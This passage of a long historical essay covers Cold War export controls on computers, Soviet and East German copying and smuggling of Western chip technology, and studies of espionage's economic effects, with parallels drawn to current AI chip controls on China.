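Thresholds suit finished products, but some officials came to think that products were the wrong thing to control. In 1976 a Defense Department task force under J. Fred Bucy of the chip company Texas Instruments argued for controlling mainly the knowledge needed to design and manufacture them. The Bucy Report stated that "Technology is not science and it is not products" (quoted in Lind and Mastanduno). A country that learns to manufacture computers can make as many as it needs and may be able to design the next model itself, whereas a computer it buys will soon be out of date.

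The Defense Department followed this advice when it drew up a Military Critical Technologies List, which covered fifteen broad fields, including software, sensors and computer networking. Knowledge is harder to define in a rule than a computer's speed is. An engineer's understanding of how to raise a chip factory's output can't be measured in Mtops, and it serves both civilian and military production.

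The Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985), a white paper based partly on information from inside the Soviet programme, suggests that equipment mattered just as much as knowledge. It describes one Soviet effort to obtain documents and single examples for copying, and another to obtain manufacturing and test equipment in bulk for direct use in factories. The Soviet electronics industry wanted an American memory-chip tester for both purposes. Copying the design saved several hundred person-years of work, but the industry had also asked for more of the machines to put on production lines. Soviet factories would have had less need to buy equipment in bulk if they had lacked only knowledge.

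The two arguments are compatible because a good manufacturing tool contains much of its maker's know-how. The US controls of October 2022 restricted chips and tools, and also restricted Americans from helping advanced Chinese chip factories.

### Why control lists grow

Supporters of the chip controls promised to keep them narrow. Lind and Mastanduno doubt that any government can do so for long, and give three reasons from the Cold War. One is that civilian and military technology overlap. The Bucy Report itself argued that even commercial computers deserved control because their widespread use would improve the Soviets' "cultural preparedness" to exploit advanced technology, reasoning that would make almost any computer a military concern.

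Foreign policy crises also lengthen lists. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, American politicians were outraged to learn that the invading units had trucks from a factory with Western equipment that officials had considered harmless. Washington added six Chinese aerospace firms to the Entity List after a Chinese spy balloon crossed the United States in 2023. The third reason is domestic politics. Members of Congress publicise any sale that seems to have helped an adversary, so officials learn to refuse when in doubt. A former Biden administration official told Lind and Mastanduno about fighting "every day" to limit the growth of the chip controls.

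Control lists also shrink. The threshold for civilian buyers rose from 195 to 7,000 Mtops in five years because exporters pressed for the change and the technology was spreading anyway. The United States relaxed its policy on the H200 in much less time.

The dispute over personal computers shows both pressures. In 1984 the Pentagon wanted COCOM to control most recent models, starting with 16-bit machines such as the IBM PC, while some allies preferred to start with the newer 32-bit machines, according to Seib and Lachica (1984), in *U.S. Argues for Curb on Western Exports Of Personal Computers*. Critics asked how anyone could control a product that a traveller could buy in a department store and pack in a suitcase for Moscow. Defense officials admitted that some would get through, but they wanted to stop the Soviet Union from importing tens of thousands. Because single machines were so easy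 to smuggle, an embargo could not prevent the Soviets from having personal computers, but it might still have limited how many they had.

COCOM compromised by letting members freely export, from January 1985, computers with small memories and data rates below 2 million bits per second, a group that included the Apple II (Lachica, *Controls on Exports Of Some Computers Are Lifted by U.S.*, 1985). *New Export Rules for Computers* (San Francisco Chronicle, 1985) listed IBM's more powerful PC XT among the machines still under control, although Goodman and colleagues later wrote that the same reform had lifted controls on it.

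In 1989 Commerce Secretary Robert Mosbacher lifted export controls on more powerful PCs on the grounds of "foreign availability", after finding that 70 vendors in 11 countries outside COCOM sold comparable ones. Defense Secretary Richard Cheney protested that the decision would give the Soviet military "significant capabilities they do not now possess" (Goodwin (1989), in *Removing Controls on PCs Revives Worries on Exports*). His objection is hard to reconcile with Mosbacher's evidence that Soviet-bloc buyers were already getting such machines from Taiwan, India, Brazil and China.

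The Pentagon had a better point about the dangers of a narrow list. In 1984 COCOM was still using a list about ten years old, which restricted large, fast machines. Personal computers had since become as powerful as the mainframes of the 1970s, but defense officials complained that the list did not cover them. The chip rule of October 2022 left a similar gap by exempting fast chips with slow connections to other chips. Nvidia legally sold such chips to China for about a year, including the H800, a less powerful version of its H100. The Chinese company DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s to train V3, which it released in December 2024.

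## How the Soviet bloc copied Western computers and chips

A country that can't buy foreign computers because of an embargo can try to copy them. The Soviet Union and its allies did so on a large scale from the late 1960s. They copied an IBM design for most of their mainframes, the large general-purpose computers of the time. In the 1970s they also began to copy American microprocessors, which put a computer's processor on a single chip.

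### The choice of IBM's design

In the mid-1960s Soviet factories were making, or preparing to make, more than a dozen kinds of computer. A program written for one generally did not run on another, and disk drives and printers from different factories often did not work together. The best was the BESM-6, an original design from Sergei Lebedev's institute in Moscow. According to The Digital Antiquarian's *A Tale of the Mirror World, Part 2*, the fastest American computers of 1968 were only a little over twice as fast as it. But the Soviet Union made just 454 BESM-6s between 1967 and 1983.

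In 1964 IBM announced its System/360, a family of small and large mainframes that all ran the same instructions. A customer could therefore move to a bigger model and keep the old programs. A computer's architecture is the set of instructions and data formats that its programs rely on. Engineers can build the same architecture out of different parts, which makes it easier to copy than the machine itself.

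In January 1967 a Soviet commission under the mathematician A. A. Dorodnitsyn recommended IBM's architecture for a new series of computers called Ryad ("row"), officially the Unified System, or ES. The commission wanted the series to run software that IBM and its customers had already written. Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia, East Germany, Hungary and Poland were reluctant to join the project because they had their own computer plans, but they later did.

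The Soviet government considered a third option besides IBM and native designs. Przhijalkovskiy's *Historic Review on the ES Computers Family* recounts that in 1969 B. I. Rameev, one of the project's leaders, proposed switching to an architecture similar to IBM's that ICL in Britain and Siemens in West Germany produced under an American licence. He preferred it partly because the Europeans were ready to help. Opponents replied that IBM's system had better software, which they expected to obtain despite the embargo. In December 1969 the minister in charge decided to stay with IBM.

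V. K. Levin, who led the preliminary design, gives a more practical reason in the Russian Virtual Computer Museum's *An Essay on forming the Unified System of Electronic Computers (Part I)*. He says Moscow did not provide the foreign currency for the European licences in time, while Soviet bookshops already sold translated IBM manuals.

Software mattered so much because the Soviet Union had little of it. In September 1969 Dorodnitsyn told officials that the Soviet stock of programs was roughly equal to the American stock of 1960. According to the CIA's *Soviet RYAD Computer Program* (1973), planners also hoped to avoid the cost of developing an untested design, to reach mass production sooner, and to connect Western disk drives and printers to their own computers.

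### What the bloc got

The Soviets planned to begin series production in 1970, but the first model did not go into production until 1972. M. E. Rakovsky, a senior planning official, had spoken of making 12,000 to 15,000 modern computers between 1971 and 1975. Soviet and Bulgarian factories made 1,025 Ryads in those years, according to figures from Przhijalkovskiy, the programme's chief designer from 1977 to 1990. Industry officials had also told an American consulting firm that the Soviet Union would have 35,000 by 1980. The two countries had made 6,220 by then, and 16,919 by the time production ended in the 1990s.

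Early Ryads were expensive. The ES-1030 cost about 900,000 roubles, or $1.2 million at the official exchange rate, while the comparable IBM model cost about $250,000. The ES-1030 was also nearly three times the price of the Minsk-32, the older Soviet computer it was supposed to replace. The Soviets had meant to stop making the Minsk-32 but increased production instead.

Some models worked badly. The CIA's *Use of Western Technology in the Ryad Computers* (1980) describes fires at sites with the ES-1020 and its successor, and serious design mistakes in the larger ES-1050. Soviet engineers built the ES-1050 with fast circuits that ran extremely hot, and mounted them on boards with 12 layers of wiring. American designers used no more than four layers for a similar load, because each extra layer made a board harder to manufacture. The CIA suspected that Soviet engineers had read the many Western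 articles praising multilayer boards but missed that the enthusiasm had later faded. Some ES-1050s barely worked for long periods after installation, and Soviet factories made only 87.

Copying IBM's software saved less time than planners had hoped. Western experts judged that the bloc took about as long to copy IBM's operating systems as IBM had taken to write them. Small differences between Ryad and IBM hardware caused many problems, and young programmers found it tedious to adapt someone else's code. The copied systems kept IBM's English commands, so some operators had to work with a dictionary.

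Even so, the programme greatly increased the supply of computers that could share programs. By 1979 Ryads made up about 72 per cent of Soviet computers. By the mid-1980s, according to the CIA, the bloc seemed to be using most of the system software IBM had released before 1978.

### Why manuals helped more than machines

*The Soviet Bloc's United System of Computers* (1978), a survey in a computing journal, described the bloc's Ryad computer series as "effectively a reverse engineering" of IBM's System/360, but no Ryad exactly matched an IBM model in speed and memory. The bloc's engineers reproduced the functions of IBM's computers using parts their own factories could make.

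The CIA concluded in 1980 that IBM's technical information, both published and proprietary, had helped the Ryad designers more than studying IBM hardware had. Part of the reason is that the designers had to know what each instruction must do in order to make IBM's programs run, and they could learn this from a manual. A captured machine showed how IBM carried out those instructions with its own components, which differed from the Soviet ones.

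The CIA had some evidence that the team that built the ES-1020 tried to use IBM's microcode directly. Microcode is the lowest layer of software in many computers, and it breaks each instruction into tiny steps timed to suit the circuits. Soviet circuits ran at different speeds, so IBM's code was practically useless, and the attempt to use it may have caused the first machines to fail. Soviet programmers then had to write their own.

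Western hardware helped even less with mass production. The CIA noted in 1973 that inspecting an IBM computer probably saved time in building a prototype, but did not reduce the work of getting from the laboratory to the production line.

### Copying a chip, step by step

Copying a chip is more physical work than copying an architecture. The KR580IK80A, the Soviet version of Intel's 8080A microprocessor, is a good example because hobbyists have since taken it apart the way a copyist would take apart an American chip.

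Copying a Western chip started with getting samples. Intel introduced the 8080 in 1974, and an institute in Kiev was assigned to copy it in August 1976, according to *The Story of the Soviet 8080 Processor* (Yakovlev, 2021). Soviet intelligence services collected many samples, but Freethink's *Why the USSR and China fell behind the US* reports that the CIA made sure many of the chips reaching Soviet engineers were faulty.

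The engineers then open the chip and photograph it. A chip consists of patterned layers on a piece of silicon. The hobbyists, whose project is described on GitHub, removed the casing with hot acid, photographed the upper layers, and etched them away to see what lay beneath. The 8080 family was fairly easy to photograph because it had only one layer of metal wiring and one of conducting silicon above the base.

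The engineers trace every transistor and connection in the photographs to recover the circuit. Zeptobars' *Reverse-engineering of KR580VM80A / i8080 is complete!* (2015) reported that the Soviet chip, by then renamed, had 4,758 transistors. One engineer recovered the whole circuit, which took more than 1,000 hours according to Hackaday's *Looking Inside the KR580VM80A Soviet i8080 Clone* (2015). The hobbyists checked the result by loading it into a programmable chip and using that chip to run a Soviet home computer. Engineers in the 1970s had no such programmable chips and would have had to find their mistakes in other ways.

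Photographs of a chip can also mislead engineers trying to copy it. The designers of the Z80, a rival to the 8080, recalled deliberately using some transistors that looked like one type but behaved like another, in an interview quoted in CPU Shack's *The Story of the Soviet Z80 Processor*. One of them, Masatoshi Shima, put six of these traps in the chip.

Once copyists have the circuit, they must redraw it to suit their own factory, whose transistors may behave differently from the originals. Zeptobars' *KR580IK80A* (2012) concluded from photographs that the Soviet processor was a redesign of Intel's that ran the same programs. Some parts closely resembled the original, but the Kiev engineers had routed the wires differently and moved the contacts at the edge.

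Simpler chips in the Ryad computers show what can go wrong without a redesign. Soviet engineers first tried to copy a series of Texas Instruments circuits exactly. Their early diagrams were identical to the American ones, but later diagrams contain an extra transistor. The CIA thought that Soviet factories might have added it because they could not match the American technique of adding gold to selected parts of the chip to keep the circuits fast. The extra transistor brought the Soviet circuits up to the speed of the basic American ones, but American circuits with a similar extra transistor were almost twice as fast.

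The factory then makes a set of masks, plates that each carry the pattern for one layer, and uses them to print the layers on a silicon wafer. Each layer must line up with those below it. The narrowest lines on the first Kiev chips were six micrometres wide, or six thousandths of a millimetre.

The last job, and often the slowest, is to raise the yield, meaning the share of finished chips that work. In a simple model, flaws fall on the wafer at random, and a single flaw ruins a chip. If there are *n* flaws per chip on average, the yield is

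e^(−*n*)

If a factory's chips have an average of one flaw each, about 37 per cent of them work. If the same factory makes a chip four times as large, the average rises to four flaws and only about 2 per cent work. A factory that can make a small processor at a tolerable cost may therefore be unable to do the same with a larger one, even with a perfect copy of the circuit.

The Kiev institute completed its first prototypes in 1977 and 1978. In the early 1980s it narrowed the chip's lines to five micrometres, which made the chip a fifth smaller, and raised the clock speed from 2 to 2.5 megahertz.

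### Why the copies stayed behind

The CIA's 1985 assessment matched several American microprocessors with Soviet versions:

| American chip | Soviet version | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|
| Motorola 10800 | K1800 | 7 |
| Intel 8086 | K1810 | 6 |
| AMD 2901 | K1804 | 6 |
| Intel 8088 | name unknown | 4 |

These dates are approximate. The same assessment also dated the K1810 to 1983, which was only five years after Intel launched the 8086.

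A copyist's lag is the time before work starts plus the time the work takes. The Kiev institute began copying Intel's 8080 about two years after its launch, and the CIA dated the Soviet chip to 1978, so the lag was about four years. If the institute had then waited two years to start on each new Intel chip and taken two more to finish, it would have stayed four years behind. It could have shortened the lag by starting sooner or working faster, but it could not have overtaken Intel without designing something new.

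The first Ryad mainframes reached users seven to eight years after the IBM System/360 models they followed. A second series, based on IBM's System/370, had the same lag.

The lag grows if each copy takes longer than the one before, and copying chips became much more work. The 8080 had fewer than 5,000 transistors, the 8086 of 1978 had about 29,000, and the Intel 80386 of 1985 had about 275,000. At the pace of the hobbyist who traced the Soviet chip, tracing the 80386 would take one person about 58,000 hours, or 29 years of full-time work. The real figure could be lower because large chips contain many repeated parts. A state could also assign 29 people to the job, but they would have to coordinate their work and would end up with only a circuit diagram. Yakovlev writes that the Soviet Union copied the 8080 and 8086 but could not produce anything similar to the 80286 and 80386.

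A finished chip reveals little about how it was made. Photographs show the circuit's layout, but not the furnace temperatures, the purity of the chemicals or the many small adjustments that raised the yield, the share of chips that work. Copyists had to work these out by making chips and finding out why they failed. The CIA noted that American manufacturers credited much of their high yield to their huge production volumes, which helped them find faulty steps quickly.

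Soviet factories had far less of this practice. Companies outside the communist countries shipped more than 60 million microprocessors in 1983. The CIA suspected, on fragmentary evidence, that Soviet output was 100 to 1,000 times smaller, or roughly 60,000 to 600,000. Soviet engineers also relied heavily on designs that split a processor across several simple chips. The CIA attributed this to weak manufacturing, since a single-chip processor is cheaper and more reliable but harder to make.

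Low volume also raises costs. Kenneth Flamm, an economist who reviewed Chris Miller's history *Chip War* in 2024, points out that the cost of making a chip falls as a company's total past output grows, which gives early producers a lasting advantage. If each doubling of total output cut the unit cost by a quarter, a producer with 100 times its rival's output, or between six and seven doublings, would have unit costs about a seventh as high. With 1,000 times the output, they would be about an eighteenth as high. If Soviet chipmakers were that far behind in total output, they would have had much higher costs even with identical designs and equipment.

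### East Germany's one-megabit chip

East Germany tried hard to close the gap in memory chips. In 1977 the ruling party's Central Committee learned that the country was up to nine years behind in microelectronics, according to *GDR 1 megabit memory chip* (Marotz, 2021), an article for the DDR Museum in Berlin. The government turned to industrial espionage and spent billions on research. In 1986 it commissioned a research centre in Dresden and the optics company Carl Zeiss Jena to produce a chip that could store about a million bits, or some 35 typed pages.

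The East German leader, Erich Honecker, received the chip at a public ceremony on 12 September 1988. *Speicherbaustein U61000C*, a catalogue entry from Germany's Heinz Nixdorf MuseumsForum, records that some staff had swapped the original for a similar part shortly beforehand, and that one of them still has the original.

East Germany produced its first working example only two years after Western manufacturers had begun mass-producing such chips. But the Dresden centre made the chip only in small quantities, and each one would have cost about 100 times as much as its Western counterpart. The economic research institute IWH (2017) describes the chip as a prestige project. That price might have been acceptable to a state that needed a few chips for a missile, but East Germany needed cheap chips in large numbers to keep its machinery competitive on export markets.

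### Was copying a mistake?

In *Chip War* (2022), Miller argues that the Soviet policy of copying was bound to fail because Western chips improved too quickly and Western companies had a far larger civilian market to fund the next generation. According to Flamm's summary of the book, Miller blames the policy on the poor judgement of one powerful official in Moscow. Yakovlev calls the decision to follow IBM a tragedy, though he accepts that copying can be a useful stage of learning.

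Miller is right that a copyist who always waits for the next foreign product cannot take the lead. But copying caused the Soviet lag only if native designs would have done better, and there is little sign that they would have. The Elbrus supercomputers, which Lebedev's former institute developed separately from Ryad, were not copies of IBM machines, yet they also arrived late. By the mid-1980s the Soviet Union was further behind in supercomputers than in mainframes, although the comparison is imperfect because supercomputers are harder to build.

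Amdahl in the United States and Fujitsu and Hitachi in Japan also built IBM-compatible mainframes, and did well with them. By 1984 they were using large custom-wired chips, as IBM was. Przhijalkovskiy writes that the first Ryad with such chips appeared only in 1988, and that the factory chosen to produce it refused. The programme had already abandoned several models of its third series because it lacked suitable chips, and it fell further behind IBM.

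The Polish ES-1032 of 1974 provides a more direct test. Its designers kept the Ryad architecture but used original Texas Instruments chips and better circuit boards and memory. Przhijalkovskiy reports that the processor, memory and input-output channels fitted into one cabinet, while the Soviet ES-1033 needed three. The ES-1033 was about 11 per cent faster but used 74 per cent more power. Since both computers had the same architecture, the difference must have come mainly from the parts and how the engineers assembled them. Przhijalkovskiy complains that Soviet officials went on arguing about architecture when they should have been improving their chips.

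Levin and Przhijalkovskiy both helped to run the Ryad programme and had reason to defend it, but the comparisons with Japan and Poland support their view that IBM's architecture was a reasonable choice. The comparisons give less support to the copying of individual chips, because Fujitsu and Hitachi followed IBM's architecture while building strong chip industries of their own, which the Soviet Union failed to do.

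Soviet engineers kept the ability to design chips. The CIA cited an evaluation of one Soviet microprocessor, the K587, as evidence of original design. Flamm mentions bugging devices that American investigators found in the 1980s inside typewriters at the US embassy in Moscow. The devices dated back to the mid-1970s and reportedly contained circuits advanced for their time. These examples suggest that Soviet engineers could produce good chips in small numbers. Producing millions of them cheaply was harder, and a policy of original design would not have solved that problem.

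Copying had a drawback that planners may have underestimated. Once the bloc had thousands of IBM-compatible computers and many programs for them, it had to keep following IBM. By 1980 IBM was moving parts of its operating systems into proprietary microcode, which was harder to obtain than a manual. Copying also did not always bring the expected benefit. Two Soviet minicomputers, the SM-1 and SM-2, followed a Hewlett-Packard design but could not run Hewlett-Packard's software.

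### How much of this was due to the embargo

The Soviet Union copied IBM's computers partly because the embargo kept it from buying them freely. The government's 1967 plan for computing included imports, according to Cappiello's University of Maryland thesis. In the mid-1970s IBM discussed cooperation with the Soviet ministry responsible for Ryad, but Washington did not approve, and the talks ended after the invasion of Afghanistan.

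Yet the Soviet Union would probably have copied a good deal even without an embargo. It was short of foreign currency, and IBM's architecture attracted companies that faced no embargo. The Soviet defence ministry also required every foreign component in Ryad computers to have a Soviet equivalent. The ES-1032 broke this rule, and the Soviet Union did not import it even though it came from an ally. So even if COCOM had let Texas Instruments sell unlimited chips, Soviet factories would still have had to make their own versions.

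The embargo did little to stop the Soviet bloc from copying designs. IBM's manuals were sold openly, and Soviet owners of legally exported IBM computers could join the main IBM users' group, whose members exchanged programs. Engineers needed only one chip to recover its circuit.

Controls on manufacturing equipment had more potential to hold the Soviets back. The Digital Antiquarian notes that Soviet engineers could readily get diagrams of chips much newer than the 8080, but their factories lacked the equipment to print the finer patterns those chips needed. The United States tightened its controls from 1979, just as this equipment was becoming more specialised and harder to copy. China's position today is similar in one respect, because Huawei can design advanced AI chips without copying Nvidia's but its manufacturer, SMIC, cannot buy EUV machines.

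## How the Soviet Union acquired embargoed technology

The Kiev institute could copy Intel's 8080 from a few chips, but Soviet factories needed dozens of furnaces and printing machines to produce the copies. A September 1985 white paper from the Office of the Secretary of Defense described separate Soviet programmes for acquiring samples to copy and equipment for production. Much of the detail came from Soviet documents that a KGB officer codenamed Farewell had passed to the West.

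### Single items for weapon designers

The Military Industrial Commission, known by its Russian initials VPK, collected items for designers. Its members were the heads of the main defence manufacturing ministries, and it coordinated the development of all Soviet weapons. A request went through five steps:

1. Engineers in one of twelve industries asked for a document or a piece of equipment. In the late 1970s, for example, three ministries jointly asked for samples of computer memory for cruise missiles.
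2. The commission gave the request a priority and a budget. It allowed more than half a million dollars for research papers on US missile defence and more than $3.5 million for an American torpedo.
3. It assigned the request to one or more collectors. These included the KGB, the military intelligence service (GRU), the trade ministry, scientific bodies, and the intelligence services of allies such as Poland and East Germany.
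4. The State Committee for Science and Technology processed what the collectors brought back and monitored how the defence industries used it.
5. The ministries estimated how much money the material had saved them, and the commission put these estimates into a yearly report for the Soviet leadership.

Between 1976 and 1980 the collectors fully met more than 3,500 requests. Each year they brought in between 6,000 and 10,000 pieces of equipment and about 100,000 documents. About 90 per cent of the documents were unclassified, and many came from scientific conferences or from NASA, so an embargo on goods could do little to stop them. The most valuable material was harder to get, since about three quarters of the items the Soviets rated most important were probably under some form of Western control. Intelligence services met about 90 per cent of the most important requests.

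The collectors met about a third of all requests each year, at least in part. The Pentagon took this as a sign that Western security and export controls had some effect. But unmet requests stayed on the list and could still be met in later years. If every request had a one-in-three chance each year, about 70 per cent would be met within three years. The real share was probably lower, since collectors would meet the easy requests first. The list also grew by about 15 per cent a year, which suggests that designers found it worth using.

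### Production equipment in quantity

The trade ministry and the intelligence services ran the other programme, which the Pentagon called trade diversion. It supplied factories with equipment for their production lines. Private traders in the West did much of the buying for a fee or commission and concealed where the goods were going. The Pentagon knew of more than 300 firms in over 30 countries that had taken part. A trade ministry office staffed largely by intelligence officers seems to have managed the programme. It grew from about 12 people in 1970 to about 70 in 1983.

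The Soviets illegally acquired chipmaking equipment in quantities suited to equipping an industry. In one year in the early 1970s they got 30 crystal pullers, which grow the silicon for wafers, and 99 diffusion furnaces, which add the impurities that make silicon work as a circuit. They also got ten machines for lining up the patterns on a chip and three for testing circuits. The next year they got another 24 crystal pullers and 64 furnaces.

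By the early 1980s the Soviet Union had acquired more than 2,500 major pieces of Western chip-making equipment, covering every stage of production. This figure includes equipment that Western governments did not control, so not all of it was smuggled.

Factories also needed a steady supply of materials. Until 1980 the Soviets could legally buy electronics-grade silicon, and they imported hundreds of tons of it. After Western governments restricted sales, the Soviets kept getting silicon through intermediaries. They bought finished chips the same way, and the Pentagon thought as many as 100 million a year might be reaching the Soviet bloc.

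### How much the programmes helped

According to the Pentagon's white paper, the West's lead in microelectronics shrank from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years in 1985, largely because of the imported equipment. The paper does not explain how the lead was measured, but the 1985 figure is close to the leads in memory chips and microprocessors that the CIA found by comparing the dates of first deliveries.

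The figure for the mid-1970s is more doubtful. The Soviet version of Intel's 8080 appeared in 1978, four years after the original. That is hard to reconcile with a lead of ten years or more shortly before. The Pentagon may have used a stricter standard for the earlier date, such as one based on quality or volume of production. If so, some of the reported narrowing came from the change in standard.

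First deliveries are also a poor test of the programme's success, because its purpose was to increase production. The CIA roughly estimated that Soviet microprocessor output in 1983 was still a tiny fraction of non-communist output, despite the imported equipment.

A classified intelligence estimate gives some support to the claim that the lead had shrunk. Its summary, attached to the National Intelligence Council's *Declassification Review of NIE 11-12-83, Volumes I and II* (1984), put Soviet military technology about five years behind the West overall and computing five to 15 years behind. According to the summary, the Soviets had narrowed the US lead in nearly all key technologies, and Western technology was a major factor. But the summary also estimated that the Soviet Union had been spending about twice as much as the United States on military research and development, which could account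 for some of the progress. It does not separate the two causes.

The claims about money saved are weaker still. The Soviets believed, for example, that documents on the radar of the American F-18 fighter had saved them about five years of development and research worth $55 million. The Pentagon conceded that the managers who supplied such figures tended to inflate savings to make themselves look important. It still considered the estimates conservative and noted that they probably left out capital costs, but that omission does not correct any exaggeration in the savings the managers did count.

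Even if the figures are accurate, the VPK programme may not have saved money. The commission set aside the equivalent of about $1.4 billion a year for purchases, while the recorded savings for 1980 were about $640 million. The comparison is rough because the savings covered only some of the acquisitions and the commission may not have spent its whole budget. For a military programme, the years gained may have mattered more than the money.

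The Pentagon also had a reason to make the collectors look effective, since it used the white paper to call for stricter controls. It claimed that virtually every Soviet military research project, more than 5,000 a year, benefited from Western technology. But by its own account, Western material changed the technical approach of only about a hundred existing projects a year, though it also led to several hundred new ones and shortened more than a thousand.

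The Soviet acquisition programmes were almost certainly large. The National Academies' *Evidence on the Technology Transfer Problem* reviewed the intelligence and found that it confirmed earlier reports of the Soviet effort. The report considered it too early to judge what the then-recent tightening of controls had achieved.

### A test from East Germany

East Germany provides better evidence of what a country gains from stealing technology, because an intelligence database survived the fall of the Berlin Wall. In it, the Ministry for State Security, or Stasi, had recorded each piece of scientific and technical information that its informants in the West supplied. *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2020) uses these records to estimate how much espionage helped East German industry.

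According to an earlier version of the study (Glitz and Meyersson 2017), the database held 189,725 items from 2,968 informants and recorded each item's date, source and keywords. Half of the informants supplied four items or fewer, while one at the East German embassy in Washington supplied 5,344. Glitz and Meyersson used the keywords to match 151,627 items to 16 industrial sectors. About 100,000 of these concerned computers, electronics and office equipment.

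For each sector in East and West Germany, they calculated total factor productivity, which measures how much a sector produces from a given amount of labour and capital:

*A* = *Y* / (*K*^0.33 × *L*^0.67)

*Y* is output, *K* is the stock of buildings and machinery, and *L* is the number of workers. If two sectors have the same capital and labour but one produces twice as much, its productivity *A* is twice as high.

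They then tested whether sectors that received more information over three years closed more of the productivity gap with West Germany over the next three. They adjusted for patent applications, the size of the existing gap, lasting differences between sectors and events that affected all sectors in a given year. An increase of 1.4 items of information per million euros of output, which was the typical variation, reduced the gap by about 7 per cent. For example, if West German productivity in a sector would otherwise have been 2.8 times the East German level, it would have been about 2.6 times.

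This pattern could have arisen even if espionage had no effect, for instance if the Stasi had concentrated on sectors the government was about to favour in other ways. Glitz and Meyersson therefore repeated the analysis using only information from informants who were already active at the start of the period. They also ran a version using the sudden loss of informants, which cut the flow of information for reasons that probably had little to do with a sector's prospects. Both methods gave somewhat larger effects. As a further check, they found that East German espionage had no effect on the productivity gaps between West Germany and other developed countries.

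The published study concludes that, without espionage, East German productivity relative to West Germany would have been 13.3 per cent lower at the end of the Cold War. By that estimate, espionage raised relative productivity by about 15 per cent. The American Economic Association's *Stealing trade secrets* (2020) puts the gain at roughly 10 billion euros a year. Most of the benefit came from a few high-quality items, and sectors already close to the West German level gained most.

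The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. The 2017 version found that the average productivity gap of 189 per cent would have been 6.3 percentage points larger without espionage, which means East German productivity would have been only about 2 per cent lower relative to West Germany's. Even on the larger estimate, East Germany remained far behind with espionage. The 2017 figures imply that its average productivity in 1989 was about 35 per cent of the West German level, and on that estimate it would have been about 30 per cent without espionage.

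Espionage narrowed East Germany's productivity gap with West Germany in electronics, but a large gap remained. In the 2017 version, West German productivity in the sector was about 5.2 times the East German level in 1989 and would have been 6.6 times without espionage. One project that drew on stolen material was the one-megabit memory chip. Carl Zeiss Jena asked the Stasi for documents and samples in 1986, and a source delivered a Western memory chip in June 1988, less than three months before the ceremony with Honecker. East Germany still could not make its own version cheaply or in large numbers.

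Espionage also seems to have displaced domestic research. Glitz and Meyersson found that East German sectors that received more stolen information later applied for fewer patents. In an article excerpted by OODA Loop, Meyersson said "It's a way to keep up," but "not a strategy to become a world leader". Patents are an imperfect measure of this research, because East German employees usually had to file a type of patent that gave the state the rights.

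*Inventor Mobility After the Fall of the Berlin Wall* (Hünermund and Hipp, 2024) followed more than 25,000 East German inventors after their country's collapse and found that those in fields with more espionage were more likely to continue patenting in reunified Germany. The stolen knowledge may have given them useful skills, even if it had reduced original research in their sectors.

Historians have judged the Stasi's record less favorably. Kristie Macrakis, whose work Glitz and Meyersson discuss, thinks its technical espionage ultimately failed because secrecy prevented the open exchange that science needs. Zatlin's *Out of Sight* examines the career of Gerhardt Ronneberger, one of East Germany's most capable spies, and argues that the Stasi wasted considerable time and resources on him. Case histories like these show waste that averages can hide, but espionage could still have produced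 an overall gain, especially if a few items accounted for most of it.

East Germany's gains did not measurably reduce productivity in West German industry, since the two countries' companies hardly competed. Theft may do more damage between competitors. An abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The economics of corporate espionage* (2026) describes a study of publicly disclosed cases from 1995 to 2024. The victims' revenue and research spending fell by about 40 per cent within five years, while companies that spies had targeted unsuccessfully had no such decline. However, disclosed cases may be more damaging than the average case.

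### One sample or thousands of units

The Stasi's informants mostly supplied information, so the East German study provides little evidence about what a country gains by smuggling equipment in bulk. Export controls are much better at limiting bulk purchases than at stopping a country from getting a single sample. If controls block nine out of every ten attempts to buy a chip, a country that makes 20 separate attempts has an 88 per cent chance of getting at least one to study, but a country that needs 2,000 working chips has to try to buy about 20,000.

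Weapon designers often need only a sample or a set of documents. The CIA's *Soviet Acquisitions of Western Technology and Its National Security Implications* (1982) reports that Soviet intelligence probably obtained the plans of the American C-5A transport aircraft, and that the plans contributed significantly to a similar Soviet design. Building the weapon may still require foreign parts or machines, but sometimes very few. In the 1970s the Soviet Union legally bought American machines for grinding small, precise bearings, and only a few were enough to make all the high-quality bearings its missile designers needed.

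The Soviets had to import chip factory equipment in quantity unless their engineers could copy it from a sample, which they sometimes could. They acquired one complete set of machines for making printed circuit boards, the panels that hold and connect chips, and copied it for production lines in several military industries. Chip-making machines were harder to copy, which helps explain why the Soviets bought so many. The CIA warned in *Longer Leadtimes* that even engineers who understood an imported machine might not be able to improve on it, because they had not designed it themselves.

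Smuggling finished equipment in bulk can be worth more than spying. *Moscow's Technology Parasites*, a 1984 article in Air & Space Forces Magazine, predicted that tighter controls would push Moscow back towards espionage, which it said normally yielded less than the wholesale diversion of working hardware.

An AI data centre needs thousands of working chips to train models, run experiments and serve many users. One smuggled H200 would be of limited use even as a sample, because Huawei can already design AI chips.

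Smuggling on a useful scale is still possible. Nvidia's standard servers hold eight chips each, so the 2,048 chips that DeepSeek used to train V3 would fit in 256 servers. The Soviet bloc may have obtained 100 million chips a year illegally, though most were presumably cheap parts that many companies sold. AI chips cost thousands of dollars each and only a few companies design them, so governments have a better chance of noticing large orders.

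Trained AI models are much easier to steal in useful quantities than the chips that run them. A model is a set of computer files, so a thief who steals one copy can make any number of others, but still needs chips to run them.

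## How illegal transfers were detected, and how many were missed

Customs officers can count the shipments they seize, but not the ones they miss. If seizures double, officers may be catching a larger share of smuggled goods, or smugglers may be sending twice as much. To estimate the share it misses, an agency needs a second record of the same shipments, such as the buyer's own files.

Suppose customs seized 40 shipments, and a defector then hands over a list of 100 that the other side attempted. Ten of the seized shipments are on the list, so customs caught 10 per cent of the listed shipments. If it caught the same share of all shipments, there were 400. The general formula is

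*a* × *b* / *c*

where *a* and *b* are the numbers of shipments in the two records and *c* is the number that appear in both. The estimate will be too low if both records favour the same kind of shipment, such as large and careless ones, because the overlap will then be larger than chance would produce.

### An insider in the KGB

The KGB officer codenamed Farewell was Vladimir Vetrov, an engineer who evaluated the technology that Soviet collectors brought home. He gave France about 4,000 documents, and President Mitterrand told President Reagan about him in the summer of 1981. *Duping the Soviets* (Weiss, 1996), an insider's account by a former White House official, says that a few Americans had suspected a large Soviet collection programme but could not document it. When they asked intelligence officials to investigate, the replies included "no evidence" and "no sources". Nobody had told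 the agencies to look for such evidence. Proof came about 11 years after the KGB set up its new collection directorate in 1970.

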